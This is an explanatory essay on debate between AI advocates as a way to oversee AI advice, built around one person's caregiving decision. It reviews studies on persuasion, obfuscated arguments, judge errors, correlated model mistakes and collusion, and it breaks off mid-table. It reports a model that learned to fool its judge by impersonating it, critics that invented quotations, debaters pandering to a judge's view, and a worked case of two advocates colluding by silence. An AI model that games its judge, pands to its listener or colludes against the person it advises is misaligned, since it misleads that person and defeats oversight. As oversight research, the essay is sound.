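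On questions about a hidden text, judges were more accurate with the single adviser than with the debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with the single adviser. But judges noticed the adviser's mistakes much more often when it had an opponent. Debate therefore hurts a little when the advice is good and helps when it is bad. Ruth could reasonably want a debate if she has reason to distrust her adviser or if a mistake would be hard to undo.

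In open consultancy, the adviser still argues only for its own answer. None of the human experiments includes an assistant that tries to present both cases fairly, which is the arrangement Ruth is most likely to use. The closest evidence comes from another experiment with AI judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) included a "double consultancy", in which the judge sees a separate case for each answer but the two consultants don't respond to each other.

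| What the AI judge read | Correct on easier questions | Correct on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One case | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Both cases, without replies | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing both cases accounted for almost all of debate's advantage on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones. A single adviser could in principle write both cases and give Ruth most of the same benefit. But each consultant in this experiment defended only one side. An adviser that writes both cases might argue less well for the one it disagrees with, as Mill feared teachers would.

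Other results also suggest that replies add less than the theory of debate predicts. The rebuttals that Parrish and colleagues added in their second experiment did not help. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one without a significant change in accuracy, and in Elasky and colleagues' experiment the critic's opening statement produced the whole improvement. The main evidence for replies comes from Michael and colleagues, who found that in a quarter of the debates that ended in a mistake, the judge had stopped after a single round, before the honest debater could answer a false claim. Their debaters were skilled humans, so replies may matter more when the advocates are good at finding each other's weak points.

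### Could people do as well without advice?

Debate also has to improve on what people would have concluded without any AI system. Whether it does seems to depend on whether the advocates have information the judge lacks. On questions about a hidden text, most of the AI judges that Kenton and colleagues tested did better after a debate than when they answered without one. They did better still when they could read the text themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no benefit for judges somewhat weaker than the debaters, and it reduced the accuracy of a judge that was the same model as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues suspect their judges were at a disadvantage because developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates, so people might benefit more from debate.

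The human results fit this pattern fairly well. Debate did not help people in the first two experiments, who could consult the story, but it did help when Michael and colleagues, and later Khan and colleagues, hid the story. In the two experiments on existing beliefs, people did better after debate than in their first answers, which give some idea of how they would have done alone. But the sessions on COVID-19 took about 11 minutes each, and a fairer comparison would have given other people that long with a search engine. More time to think might also have led people to correct some of their mistakes.

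Ruth's position is a mixture of the two. AI systems probably know more than she does about the cost of care and how her mother's condition is likely to develop, so on these questions she is like a judge who can't see the story. But only she knows how she gets on with her mother and what her job means to her, as if she could read the story and the advocates couldn't. The experiments suggest that she should use the advocates mainly for the first kind of question and be slower to accept their arguments about the second.

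### Accuracy and steering

All of these studies measure whether people chose the correct answer to a factual question immediately after hearing the arguments. This is relevant to steering, because an adviser that can talk people into falsehoods can presumably talk them into other things too. But an accuracy of 70% after a debate doesn't show why the other 30% of verdicts were wrong. Some judges may have followed a reasonable argument to the wrong conclusion, while others may have sided with the advocate that wrote better or spoke last.

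The persuasion technique an AI uses doesn't show whether it is informing people or misleading them. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the techniques in their transcripts. Emotional techniques, such as building rapport or telling stories, were rare. Both debaters and consultants relied mostly on presenting conflicting evidence. Even consultants arguing for a falsehood did this in 43% to 48% of cases, and they misled many people.

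Ruth could protect herself better if she knew when a debate had misled her, and a person's confidence is some guide to this. In the study by Khan and colleagues, judges were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Confidence was a less reliable guide for people who arrived with beliefs of their own. In the study by Carro and colleagues, only 75% of those who were at least 85% confident were right, and the judges of the COVID-19 claims were most overconfident when they felt surest. Ruth also starts with a view, so her confidence is probably more like theirs.

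Michael and colleagues point out a further problem with using debate for people's own questions. In their experiment, the right answer was whatever the question's writer had marked as correct. When a user asks an unclear question, what counts as a good answer depends on that person's situation, values and goals, which the debaters would have to know or ask about. A debater could also persuade someone to accept a framing of the question that leads to an answer against their own interests. For example, Ruth's advocates might get her to see her decision as a test of whether she is a good daughter, and then make only accurate claims in arguing about it. Moral questions have no answer key, so debates on them need some other measure of whether the person was steered.

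## What happens when one side argues better than the other

In most experiments on AI debate, the two advocates are copies of one model, so they are equally skilled. Ruth's advocates may not be, since one could be a newer model or have the side that is easier to argue. Irving and colleagues expected the truth to have an advantage, because lies are harder to defend than to refute. But that advantage may not be enough to make up for a weak advocate, as the badly chosen quotations in Khan and colleagues' debates showed.

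The advantage the truth would need can be calculated from the odds of a right verdict. In Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19, where the advocates were evenly matched, people ended up right about 70% of the time, or at odds of about 7 to 3. If a stronger advocate multiplies the odds of a verdict for its own side by k, the odds of a right verdict are 7/3 × k when it has the true side and 7/3 ÷ k when it has the false one.

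| k | Right when the stronger advocate has the true side | Right when it has the false side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1.4 | 77% | 63% | 70% |
| 2 | 82% | 54% | 68% |
| 3 | 88% | 44% | 66% |

Once k passes 7/3, or about 2.3, the stronger advocate usually wins even when it is wrong. Average accuracy would hardly show this. When k is 3, the average is only four points lower than in an even match, but accuracy is 44 points lower when the stronger advocate is wrong than when it is right.

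### More claims, faster

One way a side can gain an advantage is by writing more. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's attitudes on British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered in under a second.

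Coaching barely helped the debaters. After about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since the share of inaccurate claims they heard had almost no relation to whether they felt lied to.

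Each conversation in these experiments had only one persuader, so any account of two arguing against each other is an inference. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, and going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If the effects of opposing advocates subtract, an advocate with 20 claims against an opponent's 10 would pull Ruth about 2.6 points toward its side, as would one with 40 against 20, and equal numbers of claims would cancel out.

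The effects may not simply subtract. One good reply can refute several weak claims, which would make quantity less valuable in a debate than in a one-sided conversation. But Ruth might stop checking claims after the first dozen and count them instead. In that case, I expect a slow or brief opponent would do badly, however good its points were.

Giving both sides the same model wouldn't guarantee an even match. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If a model argues readily for leaving a job but hedges every reason for staying, two copies of it will give Ruth an uneven debate.

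When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is more reassuring about opinions than about decisions like resigning, which are hard to take back.

### Presentation alone

An advocate can also gain an advantage without adding any facts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this with detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). Each of 369 people read one debate in which one AI advocate accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had either the culprit's accuser or the innocent suspect's accuser argue in a style designed to exploit a common bias in human judgment, and left the other advocate's words unchanged.

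The four styles the researchers tried moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each style had an estimated effect of 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

This is close to having one advocate with an advantage argue each side in turn, a test that earlier debate experiments lacked. The 8.6 points are half the difference between giving the style to one side and giving it to the other, so the full difference is about 17 points. In terms of odds, k is about 1.4. In debates like those about COVID-19, an advantage of that size would shrink the true side's lead but not reverse it.

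A small advantage in style can decide a close debate, and Liu and colleagues' own debates were close. People named the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, so they were right only about half the time overall. The stories were deliberately hard. The innocent suspect was the one earlier readers had most often thought guilty, and the people judging the debates hadn't read the story.

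The effect might be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only the rewritten debates that moved at least one of six AI models toward the styled side and none away from it. It might also be larger, because they did not tailor the arguments to individual readers.

Liu and colleagues say that showing users competing arguments wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk from persuasive AI. Their experiment shows that an adviser's style still has an effect when the adviser has an opponent. But because no group heard a single adviser using the same styles, the experiment can't show how much an opponent reduces that effect.

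Noticing the style may help people resist it. Only 30% of people who read a manipulated debate could identify the side using the style. They chose that side 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. But they answered this question after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Among people who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Ruth has less physical evidence to go on, but she could start with facts she can look up, such as the price of care.

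### Belief and speaking order

Mill thought that people who believe a case argue it best. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar in AI models. They asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, several times each in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently. They treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated the questions in pairs, arguing both sides, before an AI judge.

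All four models won more often when they argued for the side they believed. The judge's own opinion could explain much of this, so the result doesn't by itself show that conviction makes a model more persuasive. The judge picked the same side of a question in about 85% of verdicts, whichever models were arguing. If it shared the debaters' beliefs, their preferred side would usually win however well they argued.

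A second AI model compared individual arguments without being told who had written them or what the writer believed. It preferred arguments that went against the writer's beliefs and rated them clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one rejects takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as lying often does in people, although they doubt that the comparison holds for AI. Whatever the cause, Ruth can't use an argument's polish to tell which option the model would have recommended.

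When the models could choose a side and had a description of a judge who disagreed with them, they often chose the judge's side over their own. This is a problem for the original debate game, in which agents pick their own answers. If Ruth's two advocates can tell that she leans toward leaving, both might argue for leaving.

The models differed greatly in skill. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates in the format where both sides write at once. Each model argued both sides equally often, so a win rate of w implies a swing of 2w − 1, the difference between how often a side wins when the model argues for it and when the model argues against it. For o3, that swing would be at least 40 percentage points. The real figure is probably lower, because the statistical tests excluded ties and the win rate may exclude them too.

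Speaking order also matters, but the evidence conflicts on whether it helps to go first or second. When the advocates took turns, Carro and colleagues' AI judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people favoured the first speaker. The conflict could reflect a difference between people and AI judges, or it could come from the four stories Liu and colleagues used. Each story had a fixed speaking order, and the advocate who accused the culprit went first in two of them.

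AI judges can also favour a role. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a panel of AI judges gave the side opposing the motion 71.7% of the wins on topics that were meant to be balanced. The researchers couldn't explain this and did not rely on the panel. The direction of such biases is hard to predict, so varying the order and the roles seems safer than trying to correct for the biases afterwards.

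### Flaws that nobody can find

In the cases so far, one side argued better because it had more skill or a better position. A false case can also win because it is too complicated for an equally capable opponent to refute.

Suppose the advocate for leaving claims that Ruth can afford to stop work, based on a projection that uses 40 assumptions about things like care costs and interest rates. The other advocate has good reason to think this is false, because people in Ruth's position usually run short of money. But each assumption looks reasonable, and the advocate can't tell which one is wrong. Under the original rules, it has to pick one to challenge. If exactly one is wrong, it has a 1 in 40 chance of picking it. If it picks any other, Ruth checks a sound assumption and sides with the wrong advocate.

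Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The advocate making it doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. In the example about counting primes, Bob could always point to the false half because he could count the primes himself, but here neither advocate has a comparable way to find the false part. The problem arose without prompting in debate experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose different rules:

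1. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In Ruth's case, it could give each of the 40 assumptions a probability of 97.5%, which is the right estimate for anyone who knows that one is wrong but not which one. The prover has to find a mistake in those numbers. If it picks an assumption at random, it gains nothing on average, because 97.5% is slightly too low for the 39 sound assumptions and much too high for the flawed one. If neither debater can find an error, the estimator wins.

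The drawback is that some true arguments also lose. Even if all 40 assumptions are sound, the estimator can give each a probability of 97.5%, and those small doubts together leave the conclusion open. An honest prover therefore needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. An argument based on ten separate estimates of Ruth's costs, nine of them low enough for her to afford to leave, would be more stable than a single chain of 40 steps.

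Under these rules, an honest prover with a stable argument made of claims it can settle will win. An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover without much more computing power, even if the argument is obfuscated. But the second guarantee holds only on average across many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's strategy in complicated ways. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the researchers fixed by changing the definition of stability.

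*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations for the same class of problems. Its example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so at least a quarter of the papers she counted are incorrect or don't support the claim. If Bob picks one of those she counted at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. With ten picks, that minimum rises to about 94%.

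If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can object that her argument is too sensitive to single mistakes, and she then loses. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does.

The number of runs needed rises quickly when arguments have several layers. If checking a paper requires another argument of the same kind, and that one requires a third, Bob's chance of catching a lie in one run falls to 1 in 64, and he would need about 190 runs for a 95% chance of catching it. That many runs may be acceptable in training, where computers can hold thousands of debates, but Ruth has only one evening. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do fundamentally better without using some knowledge of how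 people judge.

She can still test how sensitive each case is by asking the advocate which assumptions would reverse its conclusion if they were slightly wrong. She could then put less trust in a case that has many such assumptions.

### When the judge has blind spots

All these rules end with a person judging some small claim, and that person can be wrong too. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists several reasons why people might make systematic mistakes, including limited attention and moral blind spots. Asking enough questions tends to cancel out random mistakes but not systematic ones, and a debater that knows about the systematic ones can steer the argument toward them. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* includes good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things that debate needs in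 order to work.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes only that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The critic may choose any set of questions up to that share and replace the judge's answers with its own. If both debaters play perfectly, an argument wins only if it would survive errors in any such set.

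Suppose there are 1,000 relevant questions and ε is 1%, so the critic can overrule the judge on ten of them. If the case for leaving rests on five of Ruth's judgments, it will fail, because the critic can overrule all five. If it instead needs a majority of 40 judgments and has 35 in its favour, it will survive, because at least 25 will remain.

The difficulty is deciding which 1,000 questions to count. If they are sampled from everything people are ordinarily asked, hardly any will concern Ruth's mother, and the critic could overrule her on every question that matters. If they come from debates between trained systems, the debaters influence the mixture and might concentrate on a kind of question that people rarely meet and usually get wrong. A judge who makes very few mistakes in ordinary life could then get most of the debated questions wrong.

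It is also hard to know what ε is. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could measure it for questions with no answer key. Irving, then at UK AISI, replied that teams of experts with more time could check some of the judge's answers. Another option is to raise ε until useful arguments stop getting through, then lower it a little. Irving admitted this isn't a great solution, because it sets the margin based on usefulness rather than safety.

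Another response is to add judges. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) proposes "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge the same debate. This helps when their mistakes are relatively uncorrelated, but it can amplify a bias they share. The table gives the chance that a majority is right when each juror votes separately.

| Chance that each juror is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
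|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 92% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% |

In the second row, the question plays on a common bias, so most people get it wrong. A larger jury makes the wrong answer more likely and may also make Ruth more confident in it. A skilled but dishonest advocate would try to move the debate from the first row to the second.

As with Ruth's three chatbots, jurors who are usually right add little if they make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much the error of a vote varies with K judges, each wrong with probability e, when the correlation between their errors is ρ:

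variance = e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

With no correlation, three judges cut the variance to a third of its single-judge level. With a correlation of 0.5, they cut it only to two thirds, and no number of judges could cut it below half. *SLMJury* used AI models as judges to mark answers right or wrong, and its best panel of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than its best single judge.

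There is less evidence about people. When Carro and colleagues counted votes by group, a simple majority was right 62.5% of the time, and weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised that to 65.3%. Individually, the same people were right about 61% of the time, so most of the improvement over their first answers came from the debate rather than the voting. The study was too small to measure the benefit of a jury precisely.

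It matters whom Ruth asks. Her brother grew up in the same family and may share her assumption that a daughter should do the caring, which is also convenient for him. A colleague who has never met her mother would know less but would probably make different mistakes from hers.

### What winning teaches an advocate

Liu and colleagues told their advocates which styles to use. Training rewards whatever persuades the judge, so models can also discover such methods on their own. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent prevents it.

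Researchers trained a Google Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge's verdicts determined the rewards, and the researchers used the correct answers only to monitor training. When the solver faced the judge alone, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them.

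In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held up. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

This worked only when the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to fooling the judge unless something restrains the players.

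The critic didn't become especially honest even with the limit. Critics instructed to confirm correct solutions ended up finding fault just as often as those instructed to attack. Being right also gave critics little advantage with this judge. When the researchers rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly.

Another experiment weakened the judge further by removing its private reasoning and keeping its responses under 50 words. With this weaker judge, adding a rebuttal by the solver nearly restored the accuracy that debate had achieved with the stronger judge. This is better evidence that rebuttals help than most of the experiments with untrained debaters provide. But the arguments were often bad. The critic invented quotations, and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations.

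Bad arguments matter less in training, where nobody needs to read the debates, than they would for Ruth, who would be reading them. If both advocates bluffed, their bluffs might average out to a fair verdict and still leave her with false beliefs about her pension. The experiment also covered only mathematics, where the judge can check some of the steps. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect on subjective questions.

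### Making the contest fairer

Holding both sides to the same length is the simplest remedy, and it directly addresses the advantage of quantity. This worked for the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment and for the critic in Kenton and colleagues'. But a limit can stop an honest advocate from explaining a subtle error. Refuting a claim often takes longer than making it, so an advocate that packs five false claims into 50 words may leave its opponent room to answer only one. It might be better to limit the number of claims and allow longer replies, though none of these experiments tested that.

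Speaking order can give one advocate an advantage. If both write each round at the same time, neither can answer the other's newest argument while its own goes unanswered. Ruth still has to read one of them first. To balance this, experimenters can show each order to half of the judges, but a single reader can only alternate the order from round to round.

Neither change helps if one advocate is more persuasive. In that case, the advocates can swap sides and debate again. Suppose Ruth judges the first debate and a friend judges the second, so that each hears only one version. If the same option wins both times, the advantage k cancels out, because it multiplies the odds of a right verdict in one debate and divides them by the same amount in the other. The combined odds are then (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1 (a probability of about 84%), however unequal the advocates are. If the same advocate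 wins both times, skill probably decided the result, and Ruth and her friend have learned little about the choice.

This calculation assumes that the two judges make independent mistakes. The second debate also doubles the reading, and with a k of 3, the two verdicts would point to different options more than half the time. Using two copies of one model takes less work and removes most differences in skill from the start.

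Having the advocates swap sides can't remove an advantage that comes from the side itself. The case for leaving fits into one sentence about a lonely mother, while the case for staying needs several paragraphs about pensions and paid carers. Any advocate would probably find the case for leaving easier to argue, and Ruth would find it easier to remember.

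## Whether the systems share biases or could collude

Two copies of one model are evenly matched, but they also have the same knowledge and make the same factual errors. Both experiments on people's existing beliefs, by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, used two copies of one model, so their results show how people judge that kind of debate.

Assigning sides removes some of the problem. If the model wrongly believes a claim about masks, one copy still has to argue that the claim is false, and it may find good evidence. An opponent helps much less with an error that both advocates take for granted. Suppose the model's figure for the price of live-in care is outdated and only half the current price. The advocate for staying uses it to show that Ruth can easily afford a carer. The advocate for leaving would gain a lot by refuting this, but it has the same figure and no reason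 to doubt it, so it argues about something else. Ruth may then assume the figure is right because neither advocate disputed it.

Some models also have trouble disagreeing at all. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one consistent line of reasoning because they worried that two models trained to be truthful would otherwise end up saying the same thing in different words. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026) describe a debating contest in which they instructed a system to challenge whatever the user argued. When the user argued that the Earth is round, the system agreed. The official annotators failed this reply on all four of their criteria. Six AI judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI passed it on all four, so adding AI judges from other companies would not have caught the failure.

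### How often different models make the same mistake

Ruth could choose advocates from two companies instead. Whether that helps depends on how often their models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two public collections of test results. One had 349 models answering about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and the other had 71 models answering about 14,000. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. Random choices would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

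Random choice is a weak comparison, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would presumably match more often than chance too. The more worrying result is that more accurate models matched more often. In the second collection, a pair's matching rate was only about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, but about 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. In the first collection, the increases were about 7 points for sharing a company and about 1 point for accuracy.

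*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend with a stricter measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. Goel and colleagues therefore used

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

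where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and a preliminary analysis suggested that building models on a different architecture might not reverse it.

Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

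That correlation can be turned into the chance that an opponent shares a mistake. If each model is wrong with probability e and their errors have correlation r, then

P(second is wrong, given that the first is wrong) = e + r(1 − e).

If two models each err 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second is also wrong in about 60% of the cases where the first is wrong. If their errors were unrelated, that figure would be 8%. So an opponent from another company would have been right in only about four of every ten cases where the first model was wrong.

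Strong models share a larger fraction of their mistakes than weaker models do, but they make far fewer, so their shared mistakes aren't a reason for Ruth to prefer weaker ones. Hossain and colleagues also tested five smaller models that anyone can download, which were right about 66% of the time and had an error correlation of 0.20. By the same formula, two of those would both be wrong on about 16% of questions, compared with 5% for two of the strong ones.

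Some pairs are less similar. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' answers deviated from a standard on 62 tasks. Eight of the models had an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. With so few tasks, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.35. Still, the result suggests that the choice of pair matters, and that Ruth can't tell from the company names which models are similar.

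### What five voices are worth

If Ruth consults several models and averages their estimates, say of what care will cost, correlation limits how much each extra one adds, as it does with juries. If the models' errors are of the same typical size and each pair has correlation r, then n models do only as well as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five models with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5.

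| Correlation | 2 models | 5 models | 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

However many models she adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is about 1.7 when r is 0.6.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested whether models share errors on questions that require a rough estimate of a quantity. Fifteen models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Averaging 30 answers from one model typically cut its error by 1.7%. Without any shared error, averaging would have cut it by at least 74%.

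They also let copies of a model see each other's answers and revise their own over two further rounds. The spread of the answers fell by 93%, but the error they shared stayed the same. Someone who saw only the final answers might have trusted them because they nearly all agreed. The models were fairly small, and the copies were conferring rather than arguing assigned sides, but the result is another reason to collect each model's answer before the models confer.

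The effective number is also limited, because it uses only the correlations between pairs of models. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one group, all three models miss the first question, and a different model misses each of the other questions. In a second group, all three get the first question right, and a different pair misses each of the others. In both groups, every model misses two questions and every pair shares exactly one mistake, but only the first group has a question that all three models miss.

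Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that real models are more like the first group. The study covered 67 models from 21 providers and 330 mathematics problems, 17 of which no model solved. That is 5.2% of the problems, compared with the roughly 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen problems is a small number to draw conclusions from, but voting or debating among these models' answers could not have produced a right answer to any of them.

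More often, at least one model has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote discards a right answer that only one model gives, but a debate could save it if that model is one of the advocates and the listener can check the statute it cites.

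### The option that nobody raises

Even models with no side to defend might fail to mention Ruth's brother if they all produce the same few ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models for this kind of overlap. They gave the models 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. A program then scored how similar pairs of responses were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. Responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Most responses to a request for a metaphor about time called it a river.

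The scores are less striking than they look, because two responses to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and attributed it to the responses' shared topic and format. Jiang and colleagues had used unrelated responses, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point, and a revised version of their paper acknowledges that this isn't a matched baseline. Neither team compared the responses with human ones, and people might well say "river" too. Still, pairs of responses to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did, so some convergence remains.

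Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor task with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses, but the models also made 36 other comparisons, including to a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. If advice works similarly, which nobody has shown, Ruth might learn more by asking one model for a long list of options than by asking five models for one recommendation each.

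Asking for originality helped less clearly. The most promising rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%, but they didn't reliably increase the number of distinct ideas. Ruth may therefore ask for an unusual answer and get a different one that still doesn't mention her brother. An omission is also harder for her to notice than a false claim, because it leaves her nothing to check.

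### Two advocates who both expect to win

Advocates can also share a tendency to be overconfident. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* reports 60 debates on policy motions among ten models. After each of its three speeches, every model privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 73% after the opening speeches, which the models wrote before seeing the other side's case, to 83% at the end. In 62% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75% or higher, although the two should have added up to 100%.

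When models debated identical copies of themselves, knowing that the opponent was equally capable, their confidence that they would win rose from 64% to 75%. When the researchers told them that their chance was exactly 50%, their confidence started there but still rose to 57%, though none of those debates ended with both sides above 75%. Human college debaters in earlier research were also overconfident, at 65% on average, but their confidence varied much more, so a listener could learn something from it.

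The results suggest that Ruth shouldn't weigh her advocates by how certain they sound, although the models were from early 2025 and expecting to win is different from believing that one's case is true. When the advocates are certain of opposite things, she can see that one of them must be wrong. A forecast that both accept is more dangerous. If both are confident that her mother will stay well enough to live at home for five years, neither will challenge that forecast, and each will build its case on it. Irving and colleagues suggested having debaters state their confidence, but this won't help if the opponent is overconfident about the same thing.

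### Could the advocates collude?

Advocates can share errors without intending to, but they collude when they act together toward a shared end while they are supposed to oppose each other. This requires a common aim, a way to coordinate, and a listener who can't tell that the contest is a sham.

The zero-sum rule in the original debate game is meant to remove the common aim, since no arrangement can leave both advocates better off. But this works only if the advocates care about nothing except winning. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and each advocate also gains 3 if Ruth renews her subscription. One advocate could win by telling her to close the app and phone her brother, but then she wouldn't renew, and the advocate would end up with 1. If it keeps quiet and loses, it gets −1 + 3 = 2. Its opponent then gets 1 + 3 = 4, so neither has a reason to speak up.

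The best-known argument that designers can prevent collusion is in the technologist Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). An adapted version in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* states that collusion among question-answering systems "can readily be avoided", even if they are superintelligent. It considers what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for the most self-interested system, and diversity is central to its answer. Systems with different knowledge and roles have less in common to collude over, and a plan that depends on all of them fails if one gains more by exposing it.

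Adding more systems gives better protection against collusion only if they don't all decide alike. As a rough illustration, suppose each system has a 20% chance of exposing a plan to collude. If they decide independently, the chance that none exposes it is 64% with two systems and 11% with ten. If the ten are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 80%, the same as with one system.

Critics object that systems with common training may behave alike without coordinating, and that a common owner can give them the same aim and control what the listener sees. Drexler's argument is also much harder to apply to a debate between two advocates than to a large and varied group. Some critics expect very capable systems to find any arrangement that suits them both better than opposing each other, including arrangements the designers hadn't thought to rule out. Defenders reply that such an arrangement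 may be possible without being likely, and that critics should state their assumptions before dismissing a promising approach.

The debate experiments with human judges weren't designed to detect collusion, so they can't settle this question. For someone in Ruth's position today, two advocates seem much more likely to omit the same point through shared ignorance than through collusion. But she couldn't tell which it was from the transcript, and either way she needs objections from a source that doesn't share whatever the two advocates have in common.

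### Finding an opponent that differs

Choosing models from different developers is the easiest remedy, but it seems to help only a little. The table compares error correlations within and between developers. Its last row comes from *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested 17 models on questions about images and grouped them by model family instead of developer.

| Study and task | Same developer or family | Different |
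|---|---|---|
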